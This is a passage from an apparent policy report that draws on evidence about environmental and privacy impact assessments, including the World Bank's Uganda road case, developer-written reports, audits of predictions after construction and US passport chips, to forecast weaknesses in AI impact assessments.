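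The Accountability Research Center (2018) also credits the case with the purge of a corrupt government agency. That seems overstated, because the roads authority's new director dismissed all its staff in mid-2015, before the second complaint, when the agency already faced corruption allegations.

The centre's explanation of why the Bank acted is more persuasive. It includes the partnership between villagers and campaigners, embarrassing press coverage, a strong Panel report, the commitment of senior people at the Bank and frequent pressure from the US government. Few complainants can count on all of these, and the Accountability Research Center found that managers usually respond to Panel cases defensively.

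### How typical the road was

Cases like this one reach the Panel because something has gone wrong, and the Panel warns that they do not represent the Bank's lending as a whole, according to Devex's *Lessons from the World Bank Inspection Panel on environmental assessment*. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) gives a broader picture. The group, an internal evaluator, reviewed projects approved in the financial years 1999 to 2008. *Evaluative Directions for the World Bank Group's Safeguards and Sustainability Policies* reports that environmental and social effects were significant in half of the Bank's own projects, or 1,402 of them, with commitments of $109 billion.

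The evaluators concluded that the safeguards had helped avoid or reduce large-scale harm. They judged that project design and appraisal had improved significantly since the mid-1990s but supervision was deficient. Projects that posed the greatest risk to the Bank received adequate attention, but staff did too little to distinguish between the others. The Ugandan road, which the Bank approved a year later, was in the second group. The evaluators also wanted the safeguards to cover a better range of subjects, which suggests that narrow scope was a problem in other projects too.

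A smaller study is more directly relevant to the scope of assessments. In 2016 the Bank reviewed the documents of all its investment projects in Uganda for risks to children, and a specialist visited six high-risk ones. According to the World Bank's summary, identification of these risks was generally weak, but the review found no reported case of child abuse connected with any of the projects. Assessments evidently leave out risks much more often than disasters occur. The absence of reports is not conclusive, because it took a long time for any to emerge from Bigodi, but the specialist had eventually confirmed the abuse there and knew how to ask about it.

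### What the Bank changed

In 2010 the evaluators had recommended moving oversight of safeguards, and the budget for it, from the managers responsible for the loans to environmental and social units. Bank managers disagreed, according to World Bank Independent Evaluation Group records. After Uganda, the Bank's reviewers made a similar but more limited recommendation, that environmental and social specialists set the safeguard ratings. The Bank also set up a task force on gender-based violence and wrote guidance for staff on the arrival of large numbers of workers.

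A new set of rules, the Environmental and Social Framework, took effect in 2018. The Board approved it on 4 August 2016, the day the Panel delivered its report on the road, so it was probably not a product of the scandal. The framework contains ten standards, and borrowers must now deal explicitly with working conditions, community safety, vulnerable groups and complaints procedures, as well as resettlement. If staff attend mainly to subjects that have their own rules, these standards should make assessments broader. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024) sets out a plan to evaluate whether the framework works in practice.

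### The expectation on scoping

AI impact assessments will probably cover the direct, measurable effects of a system as its proponent describes it, and miss indirect social effects that depend on how people respond to it. A welfare agency that buys software to score housing applications would report how often the scores are wrong and whether they differ between groups. It would say much less about caseworkers who stop reading the files once they have a score, or about families who never apply because their neighbours were refused.

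An assessment should count as covering an effect only if the agency estimated the effect, or proposed a specific remedy and made someone responsible for it. A passing mention should not count, since the Ugandan assessment had one. If assessments regularly cover indirect effects this way, the expectation is wrong.

The Bank's experience also suggests that the wording of the rule matters. An agency that has to explain how caseworkers will use the scores is likely to examine their behaviour more closely than one that only has to describe "social impacts". This evidence comes from one lender, though, and mostly from one country. The welfare agency is also better placed than the Bank was, because it can check its own records to see how often caseworkers overrule a score, while nobody recorded what road workers did after work.

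## Assessments written by the developer: what comparisons of reports found

Even when an assessment covers the right effects, the person who judges how serious they are usually works for the developer. In Uganda the borrower prepared the study of its own road, and most systems for assessing mines, dams and quarries work similarly.

### How a developer's report comes about

The quarry company from the earlier example would ask several consultancies for bids and hire one. Developers usually lack enough environmental expertise to do the work themselves, according to *Assessing the Visualization-Based Decision Support System for Environmental Impact Assessments*. The consultants can count birds and model dust on their own, but only the company can tell them how much rock it will dig and how often it will blast. They send their draft to the company before the regulator or the village sees anything,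 and the company can then question a finding, supply a different figure or change the plans.

The company that hires consultants to assess its quarry also decides whether to hire them for the next one. This can affect the assessment even if nobody lies, because many findings could reasonably go either way, and calling a doubtful effect "significant" makes trouble for the client. In the United States, that finding can lead to a full environmental impact statement, which costs more.

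People in the field know about this bias. In a questionnaire reported in *Evaluating Pro Project Bias in EIA*, 51% of the answers named the deciding authority as responsible for detecting and acting on bias towards the project, 36% named the consultancy and 13% named the proponent.

### Why developers keep the job

The usual defence of having developers write the assessments is that they know most about the project. York (1972) made this argument on behalf of an engineering firm in *Preparation of Environmental Impact Statements Comments in Panel Discussion*, two years after the US Act took effect. A federal appeals court had just ruled in the Greene County case that the Federal Power Commission could not use an applicant's statement in place of its own. Practice has mostly followed York's view since. In 2018 a speaker at a Canadian parliamentary committee said that a study by a federal agency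 was "simply not in the tradition of impact assessments" (openparliament.ca, 2018).

Having the developer write the assessment also spares taxpayers the cost of the study, and puts the work with the only party that can still change the design. If the consultants find a badger sett under the planned access road, the company can move the road the same week.

All this justifies letting the company describe its quarry and propose remedies, but it is a much weaker reason to let the company judge whether the harm is acceptable. Ehrlich and Ross (2015) explain in *The significance spectrum and EIA significance determinations* that significance depends partly on measurable things, such as the size and extent of an effect, and partly on what society is prepared to accept. A quarry company has no special knowledge of what society is prepared to accept.

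### What 68 reports had in common

Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, compared 68 reports from seven jurisdictions: British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They used the ten most recent reports from each, except in New Zealand, where they could find only seven, and Queensland, where they used eleven. Most of the assessments began between 2012 and 2015.

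Nine of the researchers read the reports and recorded how many effects each one listed, how many it classed as significant, and what mitigation it proposed. They kept the reports' own classifications, but some items needed interpretation, such as whether a promise was too vague to mean anything. For these they used fixed categories, practised together on the same report and compared their results.

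The number of possible effects varied widely from place to place, but the number of significant ones was low everywhere. The median report listed two significant effects from the project itself and no significant cumulative effects, which are effects in combination with other projects.

Singh and colleagues offer two explanations. Assessment may work well, so that only fairly harmless projects reach a finished report, or the methods may be biased against finding significant harm. The counts are consistent with both explanations, so the researchers also looked at how the assessors reached their conclusions.

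| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 68 reports |
|---|---|
| Professional judgement behind most or all findings on significance | 100% |
| No clear account of the criteria for significance | 69% |
| A numerical threshold for at least some effects | 48% |
| Cumulative effects assessed with no explanation of the method | 28% |
| Possible amplifying or offsetting interactions between cumulative effects | 4% |
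| An assessment of both how well mitigation would work and how uncertain that was | 0% |

In more than two-thirds of the reports, a reader could not tell what standard the experts had applied when they used their professional judgement. Such judgement is unavoidable, and an experienced ecologist's view is worth having.

Mitigation made the largest difference to the results. About a fifth of the reports rated the significance of effects both before and after mitigation. In these reports, assessors initially rated 447 effects with proposed remedies as significant, then reclassified 425 of them (95%) as not significant after accounting for the remedies. Some of the remedies were probably sound, but assessors generally assumed that remedies would work, even those with a poor record in published research, such as building new fish habitat to replace what a project destroys. In a typical report,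 between 5% and 11% of the measures had an escape clause such as "where feasible" or "to the extent possible". Finding out whether the measures work after construction requires measurements at the site.

The reports paid less attention to cumulative effects. For example, two quarries in the same valley may each keep their dust within the limit but together exceed it. Most reports that explained their method only mapped where the projects' areas overlapped, and none proposed extra mitigation for the combined effect. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because a developer controls only its own site.

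The reports also drew unevenly on other people's views. Assessors had consulted political groups in 97% of cases and business groups in 88%, but community organisations in only 51%. The researchers could not tell whether the missing groups had declined, lacked the means to take part or never been invited. Indigenous groups were generally neglected, but every report from Canada and New Zealand, which have strong legal duties to consult Indigenous peoples, recorded such consultation. Assessors apparently respond to specific duties, much as they did to the World Bank's detailed rules on resettlement.

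Ten reports per jurisdiction is a small sample, and the mix of projects differed between places. More importantly, the study has no comparison group of reports by authors whom the developer did not pay. It shows weak reasoning that tends to favour the project, but not that the payment caused it. Inexperience or lack of time could produce some of the same faults. Reports from elsewhere have similar weaknesses. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance* found that the evaluation of significance was the weakest stage overall in Indian reports on air pollution. *An Evaluation of the Quality of Environmental Impact Assessment Reports*, on phone masts in Nigeria, cites research that found the same weakness across developing countries.

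### How a harm becomes "not significant"

Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018) tested whether numerical thresholds leave less room for judgement in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, which examined ten assessments from British Columbia. Assessors again found significant effects extremely rarely. They used thresholds for fewer than 10% of the things they were assessing, such as a fish population or drinking water. Whenever a predicted effect exceeded a threshold, they still called it not significant. They argued variously that the place was already over the limit, that the model was uncertain or that a laxer threshold was more suitable, or they cited the area or period affected.

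The last of these arguments is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the quarry will blast on 60 days a year. Dust at the village school will average 90 micrograms per cubic metre of air on those days and 20 on the other 305. The consultants treat anything above 50 as significant.

- Measured at the school on a blasting day, the figure is 90, so the effect is significant.
- Averaged over the whole year at the school, it is (60 × 90 + 305 × 20) ÷ 365, or about 32. The effect is not significant.
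- Averaged on a blasting day over the school and nine more distant places where the dust stays at 20, it is (90 + 9 × 20) ÷ 10, or 27. The effect is again not significant.

All three figures are correct and describe the same air. A long average can be appropriate, because some illnesses depend on exposure over years. But an asthmatic child may react to a single bad day, so the consultants would need to say which harm they were assessing and why their average suits it. If the report gives only the figure of 32, parents have no way to find out about the 90.

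Mining provides a real example of a convenient forecast period. Rock from some mines releases acid into streams for decades or centuries after the mine closes. Singh and colleagues examined nine reports on mines with this risk, and only one covered a period long enough to match the scientific evidence. Most forecasts ended between zero and four years after closure. The companies planned to treat the water, but reviews have found that such treatment often fails without upkeep, and a forecast that ends four years after closure leaves out what happens when upkeep stops.

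The two studies share several authors and both cover British Columbia, so neither independently confirms the other. Hegmann (2019), in a critique with the same title as the British Columbian study, objected that the study defamed practitioners, expected too much science of a process that also involves values, and ignored the regulators who check the reports. Murray's team replied that the arrangement creates the conflict of interest, which does not imply that consultants are corrupt. They added that complexity could not explain why the judgement was the same every time a prediction crossed a threshold. This is a strong point, because honest uncertainty should sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion.

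The team compared the developers' findings on significance with the final official decisions and found that 93–95% were identical. They attribute this to regulators having to work from the developer's analysis, even though they are financially independent of the developer. Given how the thresholds were handled, this explanation is more plausible than the reports being nearly always right.

### Independent reviewers

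The most direct check is to have outside experts examine each report before the decision. Transparency International's *Strengthening the independence of EPAs and participation in EIAs* describes the Dutch EIA Commission, which has done this since the late 1980s but can only advise. Brazil's federal environment agency has more power, because it can demand more information or refuse the licence. For some projects it assembles a team from several disciplines, which sets the scope of the study and later evaluates the result.

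Such reviewers have the expertise to question a dust model, and they can do so while the answer can still affect the decision. However, the public usually pays for them, and they start from somebody else's data. In *Progressing quality control in environmental impact assessment beyond legislative compliance*, Bond, Fischer and Fothergill found no systematic evaluations of these arrangements, including of their effect on decisions. The Brazilian reports in Singh's sample identified as few significant effects as the others, but Singh's team did not examine what the reviewers did with those reports.

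### Licences and quality marks

Other governments regulate the consultants. China began licensing them in 1986 and Flanders in 1989, and South Africa requires them to register. The EU directive requires "competent experts" but not a certificate. A licence can keep out unqualified people, and the threat of losing it might make a consultant more careful. But a licensed consultant still works for the developer, and the evidence on licensing's effects is no more systematic than the evidence on independent review.

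In 2011 a professional institute launched a voluntary scheme in Britain, the EIA Quality Mark. A consultancy pays an application fee of £2,200 to £2,750 and a smaller annual fee. Independent experts interview its staff and check one of its recent reports, chosen at random, and a second if the first raises concerns. A consultancy that repeatedly falls short of the standard must submit an improvement plan or leave the scheme. By 2016 the scheme had 56 members, which produced at least a third of British assessments.

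Bond, Fischer and Fothergill found modest improvements in members' reports, for instance in how completely they covered the likely effects, but could not show that the scheme had caused them. Reports were getting better long before the scheme existed. In earlier British samples, the share that reviewers rated satisfactory rose from 58% in 1990–91 to 66% in 1994–96. Evidence that assessment had influenced the design of projects did not improve. Fothergill worked for the institute that runs the scheme, earns money from it and supplied the data, so the gains deserve some caution.

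The scheme also has two built-in limits. Its reviewers are not specialists in every subject, so they can check that a consultant has justified a method but often can't tell whether it was the right one. They also read the report after the consultancy has submitted it, which is too late to affect that project, so any improvement in the consultancy's later reports doesn't help people living beside a quarry that was badly assessed.

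### Changing who writes, or what they must show

A regulator could instead choose the consultants and bill the developer, though none of these comparisons tested that arrangement. The consultants would then want to please the regulator, which addresses the incentive more directly than any licence. They would still need the developer's data, and the developer might be slower to change its plans for a team it had not hired. Having a government agency write the assessment doesn't guarantee independence either, since a US agency may be proposing the project it assesses.

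In five of the seven New Zealand reports, teams of Māori stakeholders identified the cultural values at risk and judged the effects on them. The people judging these effects therefore had a stake in avoiding harm, not only in the project. But they judged only cultural effects, and Singh's team did not report whether their judgements were harsher.

A cheaper option is to leave the developer in charge but restrict its discretion. Murray and colleagues want governments to make their thresholds legally enforceable. Singh argued in UBC News' *Industry hired experts downplay impacts of major projects* (2018) that if pollution will exceed a level of concern for human health, one would expect the assessor to call it significant. Guidance alone seems too weak. British Columbia added thresholds to its official guidance in 2013, but Horvath, speaking to fellow practitioners in *Defining Significance*,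 was still surprised at how many failed to explain how they had determined significance. Binding thresholds would help only with measurable harms, so they would not have covered the abuse in Uganda.

A neutral report helps only if officials read it fairly. Bond and colleagues argue in a 2024 thought piece that officials who already favour a project tend to pick out the evidence that supports it. In *Strengthening environmental decision making through legislation*, van der Zee proposes that assessment law include techniques to counter this bias. Independent review with the power to send a report back looks the most promising of these remedies, because it acts on the project being assessed. This judgement is based on how the remedy works, not on measured results.

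Checks on developers' assessments work better if outsiders can see the documents. Ben Collison and Alana Westwood built a database of 227 proposed Canadian mines and quarries (Policy Options, 2025; reprinted in The Energy Mix). Federal and provincial authorities had both assessed 39 of the projects, and for 64% of these the two sets of documents differed on basic facts such as output, lifespan or area. One iron mine had a capacity of 43,800 tonnes a day in the federal documents and 104,000 in the provincial ones. The differences may reflect changed plans rather than an attempt to mislead regulators, but nobody could have noticed them without both sets of documents. Most documents from before 2000 were unavailable, and some authorities wanted thousands of dollars to digitise them. British Columbia was among the few places with good public records, which helps explain why researchers could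 study its assessments so closely. Even there, they found it easier to read the conclusions than to work out how they had been reached.

### The expectation on drafting

Most AI impact assessments will probably find that the risks are low, or manageable with safeguards, and give reasoning that outsiders cannot check. A welfare agency assessing its own software, for example, wants to use the software, has often already paid for it, and depends on the vendor for test results. An outside audit, which New York City requires for hiring software, helps less if the deployer picks and pays the auditor.

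Averages can hide harm here, as they do with dust. Suppose the software wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 housing applicants, an error rate of 2%. If 100 of those errors fall on the 500 applicants with no fixed address, the rate for that group is 20%. An agency that reports only the overall rate is accurate but omits the most important figure.

The environmental pattern has not carried over to AI if deployers often report serious risks that remain after safeguards, or if most published assessments contain four things: the standard for calling a risk serious, the test results behind the verdict, the group and period those results cover, and some evidence that the promised safeguards work. As with screening, a large share of "low risk" verdicts would prove little by itself. AI assessments are easier to check in one respect, because an outsider with access to the housing software could run the test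 again, whereas nobody can measure the dust from a quarry that does not yet exist.

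## Audits of environmental predictions after projects were built

Once a quarry opens, anyone with a dust gauge can check the dust forecast. Researchers call this kind of comparison a prediction audit, and it is one part of follow-up. Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues note in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* that academics have audited predictions for decades, while critics often complain that regulators and developers neglect follow-up. Most audits were therefore done out of research interest rather than to meet a legal requirement.

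### What the auditors found

In an audit published in 1987, Culhane compared 239 effects forecast in 29 US impact statements with what happened. The statements were a representative cross-section, but Culhane qualified the results because many forecasts were imprecise and the data on outcomes were patchy. Relatively few forecasts were wrong, and even fewer effects were unexpected. Yet only 30% of the effects, about 72, were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. For example, a forecast of "some effect" on groundwater would be right whether wells dropped by a centimetre or ran dry.

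In a British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) checked 865 predictions about 28 projects that had received planning permission. They visited sites, interviewed people and read documents.

- They could check 488 predictions, or 56% of the total.
- They judged 383 of those accurate or nearly accurate. As a share of the checkable predictions, that is 383 ÷ 488, or 78.5%, which they round up to 79%.
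- As a share of all the predictions, it is 383 ÷ 865, or 44%.

Neither percentage is the true accuracy rate, because nobody knows how the other 377 predictions turned out. The true rate could be anywhere from 44%, if all of them were wrong, to 88%, if all of them were right. The main obstacles to checking them were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. It would be rash to assume that they were as accurate as the rest, because vague wording may mean that the assessors had never worked out an answer.

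Wood and colleagues found only six effects that nobody had predicted. Similarly, *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for Australia and New Zealand, says that assessors rarely miss an effect altogether but often over- or underestimate it. The road in Uganda seems inconsistent with this. The discrepancy may be partly because an auditor can find an unpredicted effect only if someone recorded it or is willing to talk about it, and in Bigodi, months of official inquiries found nothing.

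The Hibernia oil platform, off Newfoundland in Canada, was much harder to audit. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) describes an audit by Locke and Storey of predictions about the project's effects on jobs, housing and local communities. The original impact statement made 143 such predictions, and the auditors considered 78 suitable for testing. Later changes to the project removed 21 of these and added 29, which left 86. Nobody had collected monitoring data for 67 of them, and the data for another 11 were inadequate, so the auditors could check only eight.

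Some of those eight were badly wrong. The employment forecast was 215% too high for 1990, the project's first year. For 1994, the busiest year, the forecast was 2,265 workers, but the actual number was 4,019. Two predictions about the fishing industry were generally accurate, but they contained no numbers.

Bailey and Hobbs's *Environmental auditing* reports more encouraging results for artificial waterways in Western Australia, both on the accuracy of predictions and on whether developers had met their conditions. But it too could not check many predictions for lack of monitoring data.

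| Predictions examined | Total | Checkable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four British assessments, reviewed in 1988 | 791 | 94 (12%) | Noble and Storey |
| Eleven Canadian hydroelectric projects | 2,073 | 29% | Noble and Storey |
| Hibernia, social and economic effects | 86 | 8 (9%) | Noble and Storey |
| 28 British projects | 865 | 488 (56%) | Wood and colleagues |

These shares are not strictly comparable. The Hibernia auditors had already discarded 65 of the original predictions, some because they were worded too generally, so the 9% figure makes the impact statement look better than it should. Wood's team did not rely only on official monitoring, so its higher share may reflect the auditors' effort as much as better predictions.

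### What makes a prediction uncheckable

An assessment of the limestone quarry could forecast that dust at the village school "may increase slightly". It could instead forecast that dust there will average no more than 90 micrograms per cubic metre on blasting days in the quarry's second year, compared with 20 in the year before work began. A parent with a dust gauge could test the second forecast, because it gives a quantity, a place, a date and a starting level (baseline). The first is almost impossible to disprove, which makes it safer for a consultant whose client wants approval.

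The baseline is often the hardest part to supply. Learning how much a river or an animal population varies naturally can take several seasons of measurement, and developers seldom wait that long. At Ekati, a diamond mine in northern Canada, most of the predictions about wildlife and water relied on a single field season. An auditor who doesn't know how many caribou usually pass the site can't tell later whether the mine drove them away.

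Collecting a lot of data does not always help. The operator of the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan told a review panel that it had monitored the area for two decades and had results from about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish. But the method of testing fish had changed three times between 1982 and 1986, and the company had to throw away the data from 1989 and 1990 because of quality problems. Local people depended on the fish, yet few of the fish results were comparable from year to year. The company had also set up plots in 1979 to track vegetation, but by 1986 nobody could find them. The panel concluded that the monitoring programme did not meet professional standards, although regulators had approved it.

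Projects also change after the assessment. Noble and Storey cite a study of the Redcar steelworks in England, where design changes had made 73% of the predictions obsolete. In another British study, developers had changed the design of 15 out of 30 projects after submitting the impact statement. A company may have good reasons to move its quarry pit 300 metres, but the dust forecast was made for the original location.

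Promised mitigation makes predictions harder to audit. A forecast of "no significant effect after mitigation" can fail because the developer never took the measures or because they didn't work, so an auditor has to check both. The developer of the Voisey's Bay nickel mine in Labrador predicted that, after mitigation, the mine would have no significant effects on caribou, which the local Innu people relied on. It promised monitoring that would verify the predictions and show whether the mitigation worked. According to Noble and Storey, the monitoring programme it proposed was too limited to do much of this, and no regulation required caribou monitoring.

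Even an official review of predictions may not test them. For one Hong Kong project, the Environmental Protection Department's *Review of validity of EIA predictions and recommendations* acknowledges that measurements exceeded the set limits, attributes none of the breaches to the works, and concludes from the project's compliance that the predictions were accurate. But a project can comply with a limit even if the forecast was wrong. If the forecast for dust is 20, the limit is 50 and the measured level is 45, the project complies, although the dust level is more than twice the forecast. To support its conclusion on accuracy, the review would need to compare the forecasts with the measurements.

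### Why so few people go back

Before it approves a quarry, the authority can withhold consent until the company answers its questions. Afterwards, it would have to fine or close a working quarry to put the same pressure on the company, and closing it would put people out of work. The company has to pay for monitoring every year, but much of what it learns will be useful mainly to whoever assesses the next quarry. Measurements showing that the village wells are drying up may also become evidence against the company. The authority has a reason not to check the forecast too closely, because a wrong forecast would mean that it had approved the quarry on false information.

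Noble and Storey find the same conflict of interest in Canadian practice. The federal fisheries department wanted monitoring at Voisey's Bay to improve understanding of how ecosystems work, while the company wanted it mainly to avoid problems or to find and fix them. They also argue that the problem begins before approval, because developers are reluctant to admit uncertainty to the people who will decide. An assessment that presents its forecasts as reliable gives officials little reason to pay to check them.

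The best documentation of this neglect comes from British Columbia. *An Audit of the Environmental Assessment Office's Oversight of Certified Projects* (2011), by the province's Auditor General, examined what the office did after approving a project. From 1995 to April 2011, the province approved 115 projects and refused one. Every approval came with legally binding commitments, sometimes more than 100, but many were too vague to enforce. One developer only had to "explore daycare options" for local employees, and another had to avoid clearing old-growth forest "wherever possible".

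Most approvals required developers to report on their own compliance. Some reports never arrived, and if a report looked complete, the office accepted it as proof of compliance. Between 2000 and 2004, the office ran a pilot programme to check three projects. It found them mostly in compliance and corrected some breaches, but then let the programme lapse. It had never imposed a penalty, or suspended or cancelled an approval. It also did not evaluate whether mitigation had worked, so it could not say with certainty whether the 115 projects had avoided the harm that the assessments predicted.

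Limited funding was part of the problem. The office had nearly 55 staff and was assessing projects that represented more than $30 billion in potential investment. BIV, a Vancouver business newspaper, quotes a separate review that described government staff as "stretched thin" after repeated cuts and found that they did not see enforcing the approvals as their job. The government accepted all six recommendations from the Auditor General of British Columbia, which included clearer commitments and evaluations of whether mitigation had worked.

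Auditors outside British Columbia have found similar problems. When INTOSAI WGEA surveyed national audit offices in 2015, the main problem they identified in the assessment process was a lack of monitoring, follow-up and verification. Rich and poor countries both reported difficulties. Australia's auditors, for example, examined a project to dredge a river in an internationally important wetland. The developer started the last stage of the work without first submitting the required plan for replacement habitat, and its compliance reports were overdue. The environment department knew but had not told its own compliance section. Audit findings in documents released by Australia's Productivity Commission suggest the more basic problem that the department's systems for tracking when projects began were inaccurate, so it had no reliable way of enforcing conditions that developers had to meet before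 they started.

Ahammed (2007), in a study of Australia titled *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, called monitoring and auditing two of the weakest parts of EIA worldwide. More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. Muspitasari (2024), in *Environmental Assessment Follow-up in Energy Infrastructures*, compared practice in the Netherlands, Iceland and Denmark and described a reluctance to assess effects after the event. *The Environmental Impact Assessment of Sanitation Projects in Chile* sampled 76 of 5,336 projects and found enough weaknesses to recommend changes to follow-up, including a simpler procedure for penalising developers.

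### Arrangements that did better

The clearest improvement comes from giving someone on site the power to act. INTOSAI WGEA describes two Canadian building projects where heavy rain fell and contractors did not fully follow the agreed procedures. In British Columbia, the Coast Guard had required the developer to hire an environmental monitor who could order work to stop. The monitor did so when runoff threatened to cause serious damage, and the contractor had to correct the problem. On a golf course in Nova Scotia, the developer had agreed to take measures against erosion, but nobody had arranged to monitor the work, and the soil eroded. Other differences between the two sites may have mattered, but the monitor's power to stop work probably explains the better result in British Columbia. Independence cannot explain it, because the monitor worked for the developer, just as the consultants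 who write assessments do.

Oversight went further at the Ekati mine, which had a permanent independent watchdog. The mine's approval in 1996 depended on an agreement between the company and the federal and territorial governments that created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency. The company used adaptive management, which meant measuring the mine's effects, evaluating the results and changing its methods if the results were unacceptable. The agency identified problems that the company then had to consider, such as changes in oxygen levels under the winter ice, and helped the company improve its monitoring substantially. According to one account that Noble and Storey cite, the only significant harm identified in the mine's first years was to wolverines, and the company had since addressed it.

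This record is promising but short, since production had begun only in 1998. Some of the praise comes from the agency's own annual report, although an outside evaluation in 2000 also credited the agency with strong technical work. Adaptive management does not replace a watchdog. EIANZ warns that it depends on well-targeted monitoring and an effective response, so a promise to "adapt" without them is too vague to be useful.

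Enforceable conditions can give a developer a reason to make testable predictions. In Canada, the conditions of a federal approval now require the developer to check whether the assessment was accurate and whether mitigation works, according to *Post-decision Phase Activities*, published by the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada (IAAC). IAAC's *Guidance for Proponents* allows monitoring to end once the predictions have proved correct or the mitigation effective. A precise forecast therefore gives a company a way to stop paying for monitoring, because a vague one may be hard to prove right. The same rule could let a company stop too early, for instance at a mine that will not release acid until decades after it closes.

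Earlier Canadian approvals for hydroelectric dams show the value of checking what a developer reports. New reservoirs can raise mercury levels in fish, so the approvals required the developer to compare actual levels with the forecast and to report every year on fish productivity. Officials visited the sites to verify the reports, then made the developer improve its follow-up on fish spawning.

Noble and Storey argue that follow-up should assess whether a project achieved its environmental and social objectives, because checking forecasts is difficult, has done little to improve later ones and doesn't benefit most developers. Their best evidence is Hibernia, where the forecast for jobs in 1994 was far too low. The developer had built a self-contained camp to keep its workers from overwhelming nearby villages, and had planned from the outset how to enlarge it. The camp accommodated the extra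 workers, and social disruption remained small. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, by contrast, researchers monitored the effects thoroughly, but the measures taken to manage them did not work. Police recorded 250 offences, mostly related to alcohol, in five months of the busiest year of construction, compared with 309 in the whole of the previous year.

People living near a project are better off with a wrong forecast and a good contingency plan than with an accurate forecast of harm. But officials rely partly on forecasts when they approve projects, and unless someone checks those forecasts, nobody will learn which consultants or methods to distrust. An objective such as "minimal disruption" can also be as vague as any prediction. Noble and Storey suggest leaving the study of accuracy to government and academic scientists, which makes sense as long as developers have to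 share their data and someone pays the scientists.

### The expectation on follow-up

Few AI impact assessments will contain checkable predictions, and deployers will check few of those. A welfare agency, for example, is likely to write that its software will "support fair and consistent decisions". A checkable prediction would be that the software will wrongly flag no more than 5% of applicants with no fixed address in its first year, compared with the 8% whom caseworkers wrongly flagged the year before. The agency has little reason to make such a prediction, because it often needs no one's consent to start using the software, and refused applicants could cite a missed target in an appeal.

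A prediction should count as checkable only if it specifies a quantity, the group it applies to, a period and a baseline. Follow-up should count only if someone compares that prediction with the results. Deployers required to update their assessments every two years could keep making new forecasts without anyone checking the old ones. The expectation is wrong if most published assessments contain at least one checkable prediction about a serious effect and deployers usually publish a comparison with the results afterwards.

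The agency's computers can store every score, but they do not record whether the score was right. A family that the software wrongly turns away may give up, and the agency will find the mistake only if somebody re-examines a sample of refused applications. If the vendor has replaced the software by then, the results will describe a different system from the one in the forecast. An agency could deal with this by keeping a record of each version and testing it on the same past applications.

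## Privacy impact assessments: an earlier transfer to digital systems

Governments required impact assessments of software well before they wrote rules for AI. In 2002 the US Congress told federal agencies to assess how new systems would affect privacy. A broader European requirement took effect in 2018, and California has since added risk assessment rules for businesses. The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment, as with a mine or a road, but outsiders can rarely see the system. Privacy assessments are therefore a good first test of whether expectations drawn from physical projects hold for digital systems.

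### What the two laws require

Any US federal agency that develops, buys or substantially changes technology that handles identifiable personal information must conduct a privacy impact assessment, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the law, *E-Government Act of 2002*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set out what agencies must write. In Europe the duty comes from Articles 35 and 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept almost unchanged after it left the EU.

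| | US privacy impact assessment | EU data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New or substantially changed federal technology that handles identifiable information | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms |
| Author | The agency | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data |
| Content | Privacy risks, alternatives, mitigation, reasons for the final design, and choices made because of the assessment | A description of the data use, its necessity and proportionality, the risks to people, and measures against those risks |
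| Publication | Online, if "practicable" | No general duty |
| Outside check | The White House budget office receives it during the budget review | The organisation must consult the regulator before it starts if a high risk would remain |

Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, describe the US process as roughly modelled on NEPA. But Congress left out the public comment period. In 2006 a federal court refused to order the release of draft assessments of a system for screening airline passengers because they dated from before the agency's decision, when public comments would have been most useful.

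The European duty to consult a regulator is a weaker check than it looks, because the organisation largely controls whether it applies. Suppose the welfare agency from the earlier example rates the risk of wrongly refusing housing support as high. It adds a rule that a caseworker must confirm every refusal, lowers its rating to medium and no longer has to consult the regulator. But the caseworkers may simply confirm whatever the software recommends. US agencies can similarly avoid a full environmental impact statement by promising mitigation.

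### Two travel documents under one law

In the mid-2000s two US departments planned to put radio chips, which scanners can read from a distance, in travel documents. Bamberger and Mulligan found that the departments assessed the chips very differently, even though both were subject to the same law.

The State Department wanted to put radio chips in passports. Its published privacy impact assessment was about a page and a half long and mentioned neither the radio technology nor its risks. Officials had discussed "skimming", or reading a passport without its holder's knowledge, as early as January 2003, but they did not ask for tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. At first the department argued that the data needed no encryption because anyone could read it on the passport's printed page. After criticism, it added encryption, a locking code and a cover material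 that blocks skimming, and the programme started a year late.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put scannable chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of its US-VISIT border programme. It wrote two assessments of the programme, of eight and 33 pages, describing the data flows, threats and remedies, although White House guidance did not require it to assess a system that held only foreigners' data. The chip would hold only a number linked to a database, so a stranger who scanned it would learn no personal details. Officials also met privacy and immigration groups, and some of the concerns they heard affected the design.

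Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to people with expertise and standing. Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to the head of the department and stopped other officials from editing her office's assessments. Her staff included lawyers and technologists, and the main operating divisions had their own privacy officers. A committee of outside experts met quarterly and questioned officials about their projects. At the State Department, the senior official responsible for privacy also ran administration, and the post was empty for more than a year starting in 2005.

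This explanation is plausible, though it rests on two programmes and partly on an interview with Kelly herself. Homeland Security was also a new department, with fewer settled habits to overcome. The contrast seems to have extended beyond these two programmes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told the Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at Homeland Security were 25 to 35 pages (CDT, 2008).

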